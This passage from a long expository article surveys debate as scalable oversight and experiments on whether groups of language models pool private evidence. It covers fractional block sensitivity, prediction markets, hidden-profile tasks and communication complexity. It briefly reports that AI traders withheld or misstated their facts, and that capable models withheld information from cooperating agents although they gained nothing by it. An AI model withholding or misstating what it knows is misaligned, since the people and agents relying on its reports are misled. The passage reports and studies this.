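5. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

The formal name for ρ is *fractional block sensitivity*. To calculate it, call a set of sub-claims *sensitive* if reversing all of Alice's answers in that set would reverse the conclusion. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight:

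ρ = min (t₁ + … + t_q), where the weights in each sensitive set total at least 1.

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form a sensitive set, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their weights tᵢ therefore total at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

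For example, suppose a claim counts as justified if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is not justified, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, so his chance of finding a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. ρ is therefore 4.

With 99 papers, a majority is 50. If Alice says that exactly 50 support the claim, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find the error. The table shows how ρ falls as her claimed margin grows.

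| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

Parity has no such margin. If the conclusion is that an odd number of the q sub-claims are true, reversing any one answer reverses the conclusion. Every sub-claim therefore needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q whatever Alice's answers are. If the conclusion is that all q sub-claims are true, ρ is also q when Alice says yes, but it is only 1 when she says no, because Bob can go straight to a sub-claim that she says is false.

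### What it costs to catch a mistake

If ρ is no higher than the limit at every level, a single debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so about 190 debates would give the overseer a 95% chance of catching the mistake. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom would take q³ judgments, or 970,299 with 99 sub-claims at each split.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, who can see Alice's whole tree of sub-claims and ask for human judgments on those at the bottom. If ρ is at least 4 at all three levels, the checker needs at least 58 judgments to be right 95% of the time, whether or not Alice is right. In general, the number needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ.

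This lower bound assumes that the sub-claims at the bottom are all different and that human judgment is a *black box*, meaning the checker can learn what a person would say only by asking. Computer scientists have protocols that avoid such limits when they can inspect the procedure that produces the answers. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for human judgment, since they would have to "read the code" behind it.

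Splitting the proof gradually doesn't avoid the large number of judgments either. Alice could split a proof of about a million steps into halves, then quarters, and so on for 20 levels. Each split has a ρ of only 2, because both halves must be right, but over 20 levels these multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million. Random picking would then take about as many judgments as checking the whole proof.

This protocol has two advantages over the one with probability estimates. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

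### A different line from the threshold condition

Honest belief reports are guaranteed to settle a question only if it is a weighted threshold. Such a question need not have a low ρ, and a question with a low ρ need not be a weighted threshold. The table compares four conclusions, each drawn from 1,034 sub-claims.

| Conclusion | Threshold? | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most are true (Alice says two thirds are) | yes | about 4 |
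| All are true | yes | 1,034 |
| The table entry at a given address is a yes | no | 11 |
| An odd number are true | no | 1,034 |

In the third row, 1,024 of the sub-claims are entries in a table, and the other ten give the address of the entry that matters. An error can reverse the conclusion only if it affects the address or the entry at that address. Giving these 11 sub-claims a weight of 1 each and the rest a weight of 0 therefore covers every sensitive set.

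A smaller lookup shows why this kind of question is not a threshold. Suppose a product is going to one of two countries, and the question is whether it meets the safety standard of its destination. One agent knows the destination, another knows whether the product meets country A's standard, and a third knows the same for country B. Four cases are equally likely:

| Destination | Meets A's standard? | Meets B's standard? | Answer |
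|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| A | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | no |

Each agent reports a probability of 1/2 whatever it knows, so the agents learn nothing from each other's reports. In a debate, though, Alice would state all three facts. Bob would need to consider only the destination and the standard that applies there, so ρ is 2.

The two conditions differ because agents who exchange probabilities may never reveal their evidence, even when it would be easy to check, whereas a debater answers every sub-claim but the judge can't check all the answers. Parity is hard in both settings, while "all are true" is hard only in debate.

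### When debaters can show only a few arguments

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can answer as many sub-claims as she likes. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study much more limited debates, in which the listener sees only two of five facts. Each fact favours one of two options, and the right option is the one that most of the five favour. Both debaters know all five facts, while the listener starts out knowing none. A debater can't lie and can only show facts that favour its own side.

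Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the wrong option in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two facts | 4 |
| Both debaters show one fact at the same time | 5 (on average) |
| One debater shows a fact, then the other replies with one | 3 |

With one speaker, the best rule is to accept two facts only if both are among facts 1 to 3 or they are facts 4 and 5. A speaker with three favourable facts can always meet this condition. A speaker with only two can meet it in four of the ten possible cases, and those four cases are the rule's mistakes.

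The best rules for replies are less intuitive. Under one of them, only fact 2 counts as an answer to fact 1, and only fact 4 counts as an answer to fact 3. Facts 1 and 3 don't answer each other, even though they carry equal weight. The rule works because a debater who can't give the required reply reveals that the missing fact favours the other side, so the listener learns about facts that nobody showed.

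If debaters can also make claims without proving them, one proven fact is enough to avoid every mistake. The first debater lists three facts that supposedly favour its side, and the second wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. This is much like a one-level debate with ρ = 3. The second debater knows all the facts, so it can pick out a false item directly, whereas picking at random might give it only a one-in-three chance of finding one.

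In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how well a judge can do when each side has more evidence than the judge can review. In their example, two economists disagree about whether minimum wage increases have been associated with higher or lower productivity. One has 32 supporting cases and the other has eight, but the judge has time for only four from each. Both can present four, so the judge can't tell who has more support by counting the cases presented.

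The judge can instead announce in advance that some randomly chosen sets of four cases will count for more. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets of four, while the other can form only 70, so the first is far more likely to have a favoured set. If each economist knows which cases the other has, a rule of this kind picks the wrong side less than 0.004% of the time. If they don't, the judge can rank all the sets at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one, which picks the wrong side about 0.2% of the time.

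Heckett and Conitzer prove that the gap is general. As the better-supported side's advantage in available arguments grows, the judge's error can fall much faster when the debaters know each other's options than when they don't. They also prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

These low error rates depend on the side defending the correct answer having more arguments available. That is a reasonable assumption when the answer depends on the balance of evidence, but not when it depends on how facts combine. For example, neither "the customer ordered type A" nor "the warehouse sent type A" is evidence by itself that the order and the shipment match.

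### When each debater knows something different

Suppose Alice has seen the customer's order and Bob has seen the delivery record. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, to argue about whether the order and delivery match, Alice must say what the customer ordered and what the warehouse sent. She knows the first but has to guess the second. If she guesses wrong, Bob can contest that answer, and a judge who can look up the delivery will reject her claim. If she guesses right, she wins. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict, but Alice loses half the time without being dishonest. An honest Alice is guaranteed to be able to win only if she can answer every sub-claim.

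The protocol with probability estimates has a similar requirement. Irving explains in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* that Bob must know what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of the same model and Bob can see Alice's context. If Alice is a very different or stronger model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways that Bob can't defend against.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, asks when differences in knowledge make debate worthwhile. In Young's model, a fixed direction in a space of features represents what the judge values. Each debater's knowledge covers some of the directions in that space, and its best score is the length of the part of the judge's direction that it covers. Let K be the better debater's score alone, and let η be the length of the part that only the other debater adds. If debate pools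 everything they know, it improves the score by

√(K² + η²) − K.

Two debaters with the same knowledge gain nothing from debate, because η is 0. If K is 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only about 0.006, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2. Debate therefore helps little unless the debaters' knowledge differs substantially.

This formula can't describe the coin problem. If neither debater covers any part of the judge's direction, the two together don't either, so debaters who each score zero alone also score zero together. To study answers that need both debaters' knowledge, Young replaces the linear score with the smaller of two features, each known to only one debater. Each debater then scores zero alone, but the two can score above zero together.

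Young acknowledges that real criteria involve conjunctions and cut-offs that a linear score misses, but argues that the main insight doesn't depend on linearity. This is plausible if the insight is only that differences in knowledge matter. But the formula is a poor guide when pieces of evidence are worth more together than apart, which is when pooling them matters most.

Rivalry can also stop debaters from combining what they know. In another of Young's examples, each debater either contributes its knowledge or argues only for its own position. Suppose the joint answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.4 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Each debater receives this score, plus a bonus for arguing its own position.

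Say the bonus is 0.7 and debater A moves first. If A contributes, B does better by contributing too, since 1 is more than 0 + 0.7. But if A argues its own position, B will do the same, and A will receive 0.4 + 0.7, or 1.1. A therefore doesn't contribute, and the answer scores 0.4 even though B would have contributed if A had. In this example, the debaters combine their knowledge only if the bonus is below 0.6, the difference between the scores when both contribute and when neither does.

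Young concludes that debaters may need to compete less than they normally do, or cooperate instead, to combine their knowledge. The payoffs in the example are assumed, so it shows that rivalry can stop debaters from combining what they know, but not how often this happens.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, find a related problem in training, where debaters must learn the judge's standard from its verdicts. In some cases, rival debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones make only a fixed number of mistakes. For some problems, if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, even the best learner makes about k times as many mistakes.

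### How experiments have divided the evidence

Most debate experiments give the two debaters the same evidence and vary what the judge can see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this set-up. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

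In Carro and colleagues' experiments, both debaters were copies of one model and neither had privileged evidence. They argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant at the usual level.

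In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the judge see everything. One model answered a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five combinations. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

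*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses subjective questions, so neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to consult. It compares debaters who defend what they already believe with debaters who defend the opposite. Neither debater has evidence that the other lacks.

The gains when the text is hidden from the judge suggest that debaters can pass on what they both know. But none of these experiments splits the evidence so that the debaters must combine what each knows to find the answer. To test whether rival debaters can put together an answer that neither has, an experimenter could give one the order and the other the delivery record.

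## Do groups of language models fail in the predicted way?

Unlike the debate experiments, several experiments with cooperating or trading models have split the evidence so that the answer depends on combining it. The groups often miss answers that their members jointly know. That alone doesn't confirm the theory, which concerns only the information lost in the reports. Groups can also fail because members don't share their evidence or don't infer what the reports imply.

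### When only probabilities get through

Chu and Shen designed their experiments to isolate this loss. They invented small problems with fully stated probabilities, so they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer to each. Each agent receives its own evidence and reports a probability, and a fixed formula merges the reports. For comparison, a final model receives the facts themselves and gives its own probability. All the agents in a group run on the same model. The main models are two versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Chu and Shen repeated some of the tests with Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model.

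The monitoring task uses the machine with three 70% reliable sensors, each read by a different agent. Everyone also sees the result of an inspection, which is either 75% reliable or uninformative. The three sensor readings and the inspection result can combine in 16 ways for each kind of inspection, which gives 32 test patterns. With both Qwen models, corrected Bayesian pooling matched the exact pooled answer on all 32, apart from rounding.

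The choice of pooling formula affected forecast quality. Chu and Shen score forecasts by expected logarithmic loss, which is 0 for certainty in the right answer and 0.693 for always saying 50%. When the inspection was informative, corrected pooling scored 0.398, compared with 0.638 for adding up the log-odds without the correction.

The compatibility task extends the connector problem. An order and a product each have one of two connector types, one of two capacities and one of two temperature ratings. The product is compatible if its connector matches and both its ratings meet the order's requirements. Of the 64 possible combinations, Chu and Shen used four for development and 60 for the test. Corrected pooling got 44 of the 60 right with each of the three models. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so better arithmetic would not have helped. When a fixed rule forwarded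 the facts instead, the final model got all 60 right.

Getting 44 of 60 right is about what you would expect from always guessing the more common answer. Only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would be right for 46 of the 64. No rule that uses only the two exact reports can be right more often than that.

Neither agent's report depends on the connector. The agent with the order reports 1/2 if the order requires neither of the higher ratings, 1/4 if it requires one and 1/8 if it requires both. The agent with the product reports 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 if the product lacks none, one or both of those ratings, respectively.

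| Reports | Combinations | Compatible | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent reports 1/2 | 28 | 14 | 14 times |
| Both report 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 12 times |
| Any other pair | 20 | 0 | 20 times |

More rounds would not help ideal agents here. They would settle on 1/2 in the first row, 1/4 in the second and 0 in the third, and the connector would never affect these values. They would therefore reach a false consensus in more than two thirds of the combinations.

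The sensor-parity task varies the reporting loss, which is the information in the private signals that exact reports leave out. Each of two agents sees a noisy sensor and one bit of a code. The parity of the two bits is a further clue to whether the machine is faulty, but neither bit is a clue by itself, so the reports include what the sensors show but not the parity clue. Chu and Shen calculated the reporting loss for nine versions of the task, then measured how much worse the merged reports did than a model that had all the facts. The table gives both figures for the larger Qwen model, in nats.

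| Sensor reliability | Parity clue is right | Predicted loss | Measured penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 70% | 98% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| 80% | 77% | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| 65% | 90% | 0.306 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The penalty never differs from the predicted loss by more than 0.020 nats. The two have to be equal if the agents report exactly, the formula suits the problem and the final model makes no mistakes. The match is evidence that a fairly small model can behave almost like an ideal agent when it is told all the probabilities. It also confirms that such a model still incurs the full penalty. It doesn't show how many real questions resemble the task.

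The smaller Qwen model fits the prediction much less well. Even with all the facts, it gave invalid answers in 19 of 288 cases. If these count as failures, the model seems to do better with merged reports than with all the facts in six of the nine versions. If they are left out, the results still run against the prediction in the three versions that Chu and Shen designed to be equally hard for an ideal reasoner with all the facts. The measured penalty rises from 0.150 to 0.375 as the predicted loss falls from 0.393 to 0.074. The model's probability reports were off by 19 percentage points on average when the sensors were 80% reliable, and it also used the facts poorly. Ordinary mistakes like these can completely hide the structural loss in a weak model.

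Each agent in these tests reports only once, so the results show what a single set of reports leaves out. They don't show language models reaching a false consensus over several rounds, although the calculation for the compatibility task shows what ideal agents would eventually conclude.

### When the price contains the answer

Galanis's prediction markets do run for several rounds, but on questions that ideal traders would always settle. Three AI traders take turns to move a price, and each knows one or two of three facts. Every fact is equally likely to be yes or no. The markets come in four structures:

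| Structure | Each trader sees | Security pays if | The actual facts | Ideal price after each trade | Median probability on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | one fact | at least two facts are yes | all yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | about 1 |
| Medium | one fact | all three are yes | two yes, one no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | about 1 |
| Hard | one fact | all three are yes | all yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
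| Very hard | two facts | exactly two are yes | all yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with twelve teams built from eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds and opened at a price of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Some prompts told the traders to maximise their profit in the current round, and others to plan ahead. The prompts also listed how far various trades would move the price, because language models can be unreliable at arithmetic.

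All four targets are separable. In the first three structures, the target is whether most or all of the facts are yes, which is a threshold question, and the target in the hardest structure passes the voting test. Ideal traders would therefore reach the right price under any common prior, and here they would need only three trades. The experiment includes no non-separable targets, so it cannot confirm or refute the prediction that groups get stuck on them. It tests whether real models reach the right answer when ideal traders would.

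In the hardest structure, the typical market did no better than a coin toss. A trader who sees two yes facts and ignores the earlier prices will put the chance that exactly two are yes at 1/2, so we would expect a final price of 0.5 from traders who learn nothing from one another. In the hard structure, traders who ignored the earlier prices would leave the price at 0.25. The median there was 0.73, which suggests that the models learned something from the price, though not enough.

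Even that figure needs some caution, because Galanis tested each structure with only one combination of facts. A team that tends to push prices up will therefore look good only if the security pays. The weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 in both of the harder structures, although the right price was 1 in one and 0 in the other.

Letting traders post public comments in some of the markets had no significant effect on accuracy, although the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small change in the average error. Traders could have stated their facts in the comments, which would have made inference unnecessary. But they were competing for profit, and according to an AI judge that read the comments, they withheld or misstated their facts more often in the three harder structures than in the easy one. Telling traders in 1,728 later markets what the first wave had shown didn't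 improve accuracy either, and it made them less candid.

Galanis then ran 576 more markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting a market as successful if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth, the newer models did better than the four most capable teams of January in the three easier structures. They succeeded in 81% of easy markets, all of the medium ones and 51% of the hard ones, compared with 66%, 87% and 44%. In the hardest structure, they did not improve:

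| Final price in the hardest structure | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 from the truth | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anywhere else | 13.4% | 12.6% | 6.9% |

The more capable teams mostly replaced confident errors with prices near 0.5. This makes the market less dangerous to anyone who relies on it, but no more informative.

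Better reasoning would solve this market but not the two-coin problem. People also find this kind of reasoning hard. The hardest structure is a version of a well-known puzzle about inferring what others know from their silence, and Galanis cites experiments in which most people manage at most two steps of the reasoning. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

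### When agents can state their evidence

When agents can send facts, the way the answer depends on the evidence need not stop them from pooling what they know. In Chu and Shen's compatibility task, the target is not separable, yet the final model got every case right when it received all the facts. When the agents took turns choosing which facts to send, under a tight limit on message length, the smaller Qwen model got 50 of 60 cases right and the larger one got 53. In every wrong case, the final model was missing a fact it needed.

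The rules of the conversation caused most of this trouble. The first speaker needed to pass on three facts, but its instructions limited it to two. When both agents chose their facts independently and could send all of them, the final model got all 60 right.

Li and colleagues, whose evacuation task appeared earlier, study what happens without such tight limits. Their 65 tasks, called HiddenBench, follow a design from social psychology known as the *hidden profile*. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining these facts with what each member knows privately.

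GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. Li and colleagues had it produce 200 candidates and kept the 57 in which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. They also adapted five tasks from studies of people and wrote three themselves. On those last three, they compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4.1 agents:

| Correct choices | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
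|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both people and GPT-4.1 agents, but neither came close to how well they did with all the facts. The agents did better than people when given all the facts, and worse when they had to learn them from one another. Across the full set of tasks and 15 models, neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do. Larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

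Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) of 25 years of hidden-profile studies with human groups. The groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. They were also significantly less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had the full information.

It is hard to say whether the target in a hidden-profile task is separable, because that depends on which other combinations of facts could have occurred, and a task usually presents only one. The evacuation task gives some idea. The group must choose between a hill, a town beyond a tunnel and a city beyond a bridge. Four agents each hold one private fact:

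- the river is just below the bridge
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel
- a large fire has stopped the truck.

On a natural reading, the first two facts together close the bridge and the last two together close the tunnel, which leaves the hill. The answer to "Are both routes closed?" is then yes only if all four facts are true. This is a threshold question, so ideal agents with a common prior could settle it by exchanging only probabilities. Even with the same four facts, they could get stuck on "Is at least one route closed?", where the answer is yes if both facts in either pair are true.

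This distinction can't explain why the groups fail, because the agents can state their facts whichever question they face. Li and colleagues find that agents use such facts once someone has mentioned them. Hidden profiles also differ from the coin problem in that the facts everyone shares at the start point to the wrong answer, whereas Alice's coin favours neither answer. A group that agrees early also has little reason to keep asking questions.

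Agents also withhold information for reasons other than ignorance of what the others need. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a setting in which agents lose nothing by helping and are all instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The researchers automated one side of the agents' communication to distinguish unwillingness to share from inability to do the task, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

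### When the data arrives and the answer is still wrong

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces stories with computing problems, such as finding the largest number, sorting a list or checking whether a network is connected. It divides the data equally among two to 100 agents, who can send one another anything. The 1,620 experiments cover 30 tasks, three open-weight models, and different group sizes and ways of communicating. On average, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

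Tasks with more agents also have more data, so they are harder even for a single agent that has all of it. The table compares that single agent with the group for GPT-OSS-120B. In the simplest tasks, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the most demanding tasks, any agent may need data from any other.

| Agents | Simplest tasks: one agent with all the data | Simplest tasks: group | Most demanding tasks: one agent with all the data | Most demanding tasks: group |
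|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Some of these tasks have separable targets, such as the largest number, while others have non-separable ones, such as an XOR checksum, which combines all the data by parity. If agents could report only what they expected the checksum to be, their reports might reveal nothing. Yet Liu and colleagues class operations like XOR with the simplest tasks, alongside finding the largest number. Each agent can combine its own data first and send the result to a collector, so 100 agents need only 99 messages. Separability matters when agents exchange beliefs, but it doesn't affect how many messages they need once they can send data.

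Even so, the models had trouble with the checksum. In one run with 100 agents, 86 submitted 146, and the other 14 submitted 11 different values between 42 and 238. The agents failed even though they had useful things to say, and they did not end with a consensus.

Liu and colleagues classified the errors in about 300 runs, some of which had more than one kind:

- In 37% of runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough others. In one case, an agent had contacted only 28 of 100.
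- In 30%, the agents ended with different answers.
- In 29%, agents had received all the data but calculated wrongly, for example giving 619 instead of 620.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is combining the data, not communicating it. The classification of errors only partly supports this, because the most common error was to stop collecting data too soon. They also point out that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness on the simplest tasks but succeeded in only 62%. But partial correctness on those tasks includes answers that are close to the right one, and an agent can get close to a total or a maximum without receiving all the data.

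A group can also reach the right answer without pooling its evidence. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give agents different parts of a patient's record or of the reports from a disaster. They add false facts to the shared information and give one agent misleading evidence. The group must identify that agent, work out which facts are true and answer a multiple-choice question. Averaged over seven models and three sets of problems, groups answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time but scored 43.1% for recovering the true facts. They identified the agent with the misleading evidence in 14.3% of cases.

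Some of this damage comes from the false information rather than from honest agents failing to pool what they know. To separate the two, Wan and colleagues also ran a version with GPT-4o in which every fact was true and the only difficulty was that agents held different facts. The table compares these agents with a single reader who had all the facts, both on medical questions that the shared facts were enough to answer and on those that also needed private facts.

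| | True facts recovered | Question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts are enough: one reader | 88.2% | 94.3% |
| Shared facts are enough: group | 58.0% | 87.8% |
| Private facts needed: one reader | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Private facts needed: group | 58.3% | 79.7% |

Dividing the facts lowered the group's score by about 30 points on recovering them but only 7 to 11 points on answering the question. Adding the false information lowered the scores by about another 30 points on the facts and 17 to 21 on the question. The drop in fact recovery from dividing the facts cannot be structural, because each private fact is known outright by one agent, who could state it. It is impossible to tell whether the medical questions themselves are separable because, as with the hidden profiles, each case gives one set of facts and doesn't specify the alternatives.

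Groups lose less on the questions than on the facts because many questions depend on only a few of the facts. In the main experiments, false facts appeared in 14% to 19% of the explanations for correct answers and in 61% to 72% of those for wrong ones. Wan and colleagues then took 100 medical cases that a group had answered correctly while accepting something false, and asked for a full assessment of the patient based on the group's conclusions. In 43 of the cases, the resulting plan was inconsistent with the plan based on the true facts.

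## What repairs the failure, and at what cost?

Alice and Bob need only one bit to fix their problem. If Alice tells Bob how her coin landed, he can compare it with his own and say whether they differ. Sending facts also worked in Chu and Shen's compatibility task, where the final model got every case right once it had them. But some questions need far more evidence, and that evidence may be confidential or too long for anyone to read.

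### Sending evidence instead of beliefs

*Communication complexity* is the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case to answer a question, however much computing they do on their own. If Alice and Bob each hold n bits, n + 1 are always enough, because Alice can send all of hers and Bob can reply with the answer. The table shows how many bits they must exchange for Bob to learn the answer to each of four questions. For all four, there are common priors under which agents who share only their honest beliefs stop learning from each other before they reach the answer.

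| Question | If only Alice can speak | If both can speak |
|---|---|---|
| Is the total number of 1s odd? | 1 | 1 |
| Are Alice's n bits the same as Bob's? | n, or about 20 with a one-in-a-million chance of error | the same |
| What is the entry in Alice's table of n bits that Bob needs? | about n | about log₂ n, plus 1 |
| Is there a position where both have a 1? | about n | about n |

Parity takes one bit because Alice can work out whether her own number of 1s is odd and send only that. More bits are needed when more agents share the evidence. Ramamoorthy, Salamon and Santhanam (2012) point out in *Macroscopes* that if N agents hold one bit each and all speak at once, each must send its bit. They also show that when several agents may hold the same piece, one bit per piece is enough if everyone knows who holds what, because the first listed holder of each piece can send it. Without that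 knowledge, their method has each agent also say which pieces it holds. For 100 pieces and ten agents, this raises the upper limit on the bits needed from 100 to 2,000.

Checking whether two long records match takes a lot of communication only if the agents must be certain. Suppose Alice and Bob share a list of randomly chosen sets of positions. For each set, Alice sends the parity of her bits in those positions, and Bob compares it with his own. Matching records always give matching parities. If the records differ, each parity has a 1/2 chance of revealing it, so 20 parities miss a difference about once in a million times.

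Randomness helps much less with the table. If Alice sends fewer than n bits, two different tables must produce the same message. Those tables differ in at least one entry, and if Bob needs that entry, he will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), prove that Alice still needs to send a number of bits proportional to n even if she and Bob can make random choices and occasional errors. But if Bob can tell Alice which entry he needs, a table of 1,024 entries takes only ten bits for his question and one for her reply.

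Computer scientists call the last question in the table *set disjointness*, and no short conversation can settle it. In the earlier example, an intruder needs both the password and the security key for the same account. Suppose there are n accounts, Alice knows which passwords the intruder has, and Bob knows which keys. They want to know whether the intruder can get into any account.

This takes at least n bits because the agents need a different conversation for each of 2ⁿ cases. These are the cases where the intruder has the keys for exactly those accounts whose passwords are missing, so the answer is no in all of them. If two of these cases produced the same conversation, Alice's passwords from either case combined with Bob's keys from the other would produce it too. But at least one of those combinations would let the intruder in, so the agents would give a wrong answer.

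*Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021) cites a theorem of Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger that the amount the agents must communicate still grows in proportion to n, even if they can make random choices and need to be right only two thirds of the time. These are worst-case results, though. For example, if Alice knows that the intruder has only three passwords, she can name the three accounts.

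### Asking before answering

Chu and Shen tested whether language models benefit from asking first. One agent has an error code, and another has a manual that says whether each code requires a service visit. Half of the codes do, so neither agent can do better than 50% alone. Pooling their probabilities gave the right answer in 52 of 100 cases, about the same as guessing.

Messages could total at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In the one-shot version, a fixed rule selected as many rows of the manual as would fit, without using the code. Seven fit, and they included the right one in only 29 of 100 cases. When the agent with the code spoke first, the other agent could send just the relevant row. The table gives results for the larger Qwen model.

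| Entries in the manual | What the agents send | Tokens delivered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 64 | as many rows as fit | about 61 | 74 of 100 |
| 16 or 64 | the code, then one row | about 28 | 100 of 100 |
| 16 or 64 | the whole manual in compact form, with the code | 19 to 33 | 50 of 50 |
| 1,024 | the whole manual in compact form, with the code | 233 to 251 | 22 of 25 |
| 1,024 | the code, then one row | about 28 | 25 of 25 |

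The compact form packs four entries into each character. For small manuals, it removed the advantage of asking first because the whole manual fitted into one message. With 1,024 entries, the final model received the complete manual but still made three mistakes with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens. When Chu and Shen repeated the run with the same prompts and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model got all 25 right.

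Asking first reduces messaging but not necessarily computation. It took three model calls instead of one, and for the largest manuals it used about eight times as many total tokens as the one-shot run that made three mistakes.

This repair also requires the agent to ask. Gemma-4-E4B failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always because it sent an empty message. It got 35 of 50 right, compared with 37 when it received whatever rows fitted. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right row arrived. The smaller Qwen model also sometimes left out the code, and the final model then usually guessed with complete confidence.

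A question helps only if there is a small piece of evidence to ask for. The agents checking for an intruder have no such piece, since any account could be the one that matters. At the rate in this experiment, sending a yes or no for each of a million accounts would take more than 200,000 tokens. An ordinary program could compare the two lists almost instantly, so giving these agents a tool would be better than giving them a longer conversation.

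### Asking about something else

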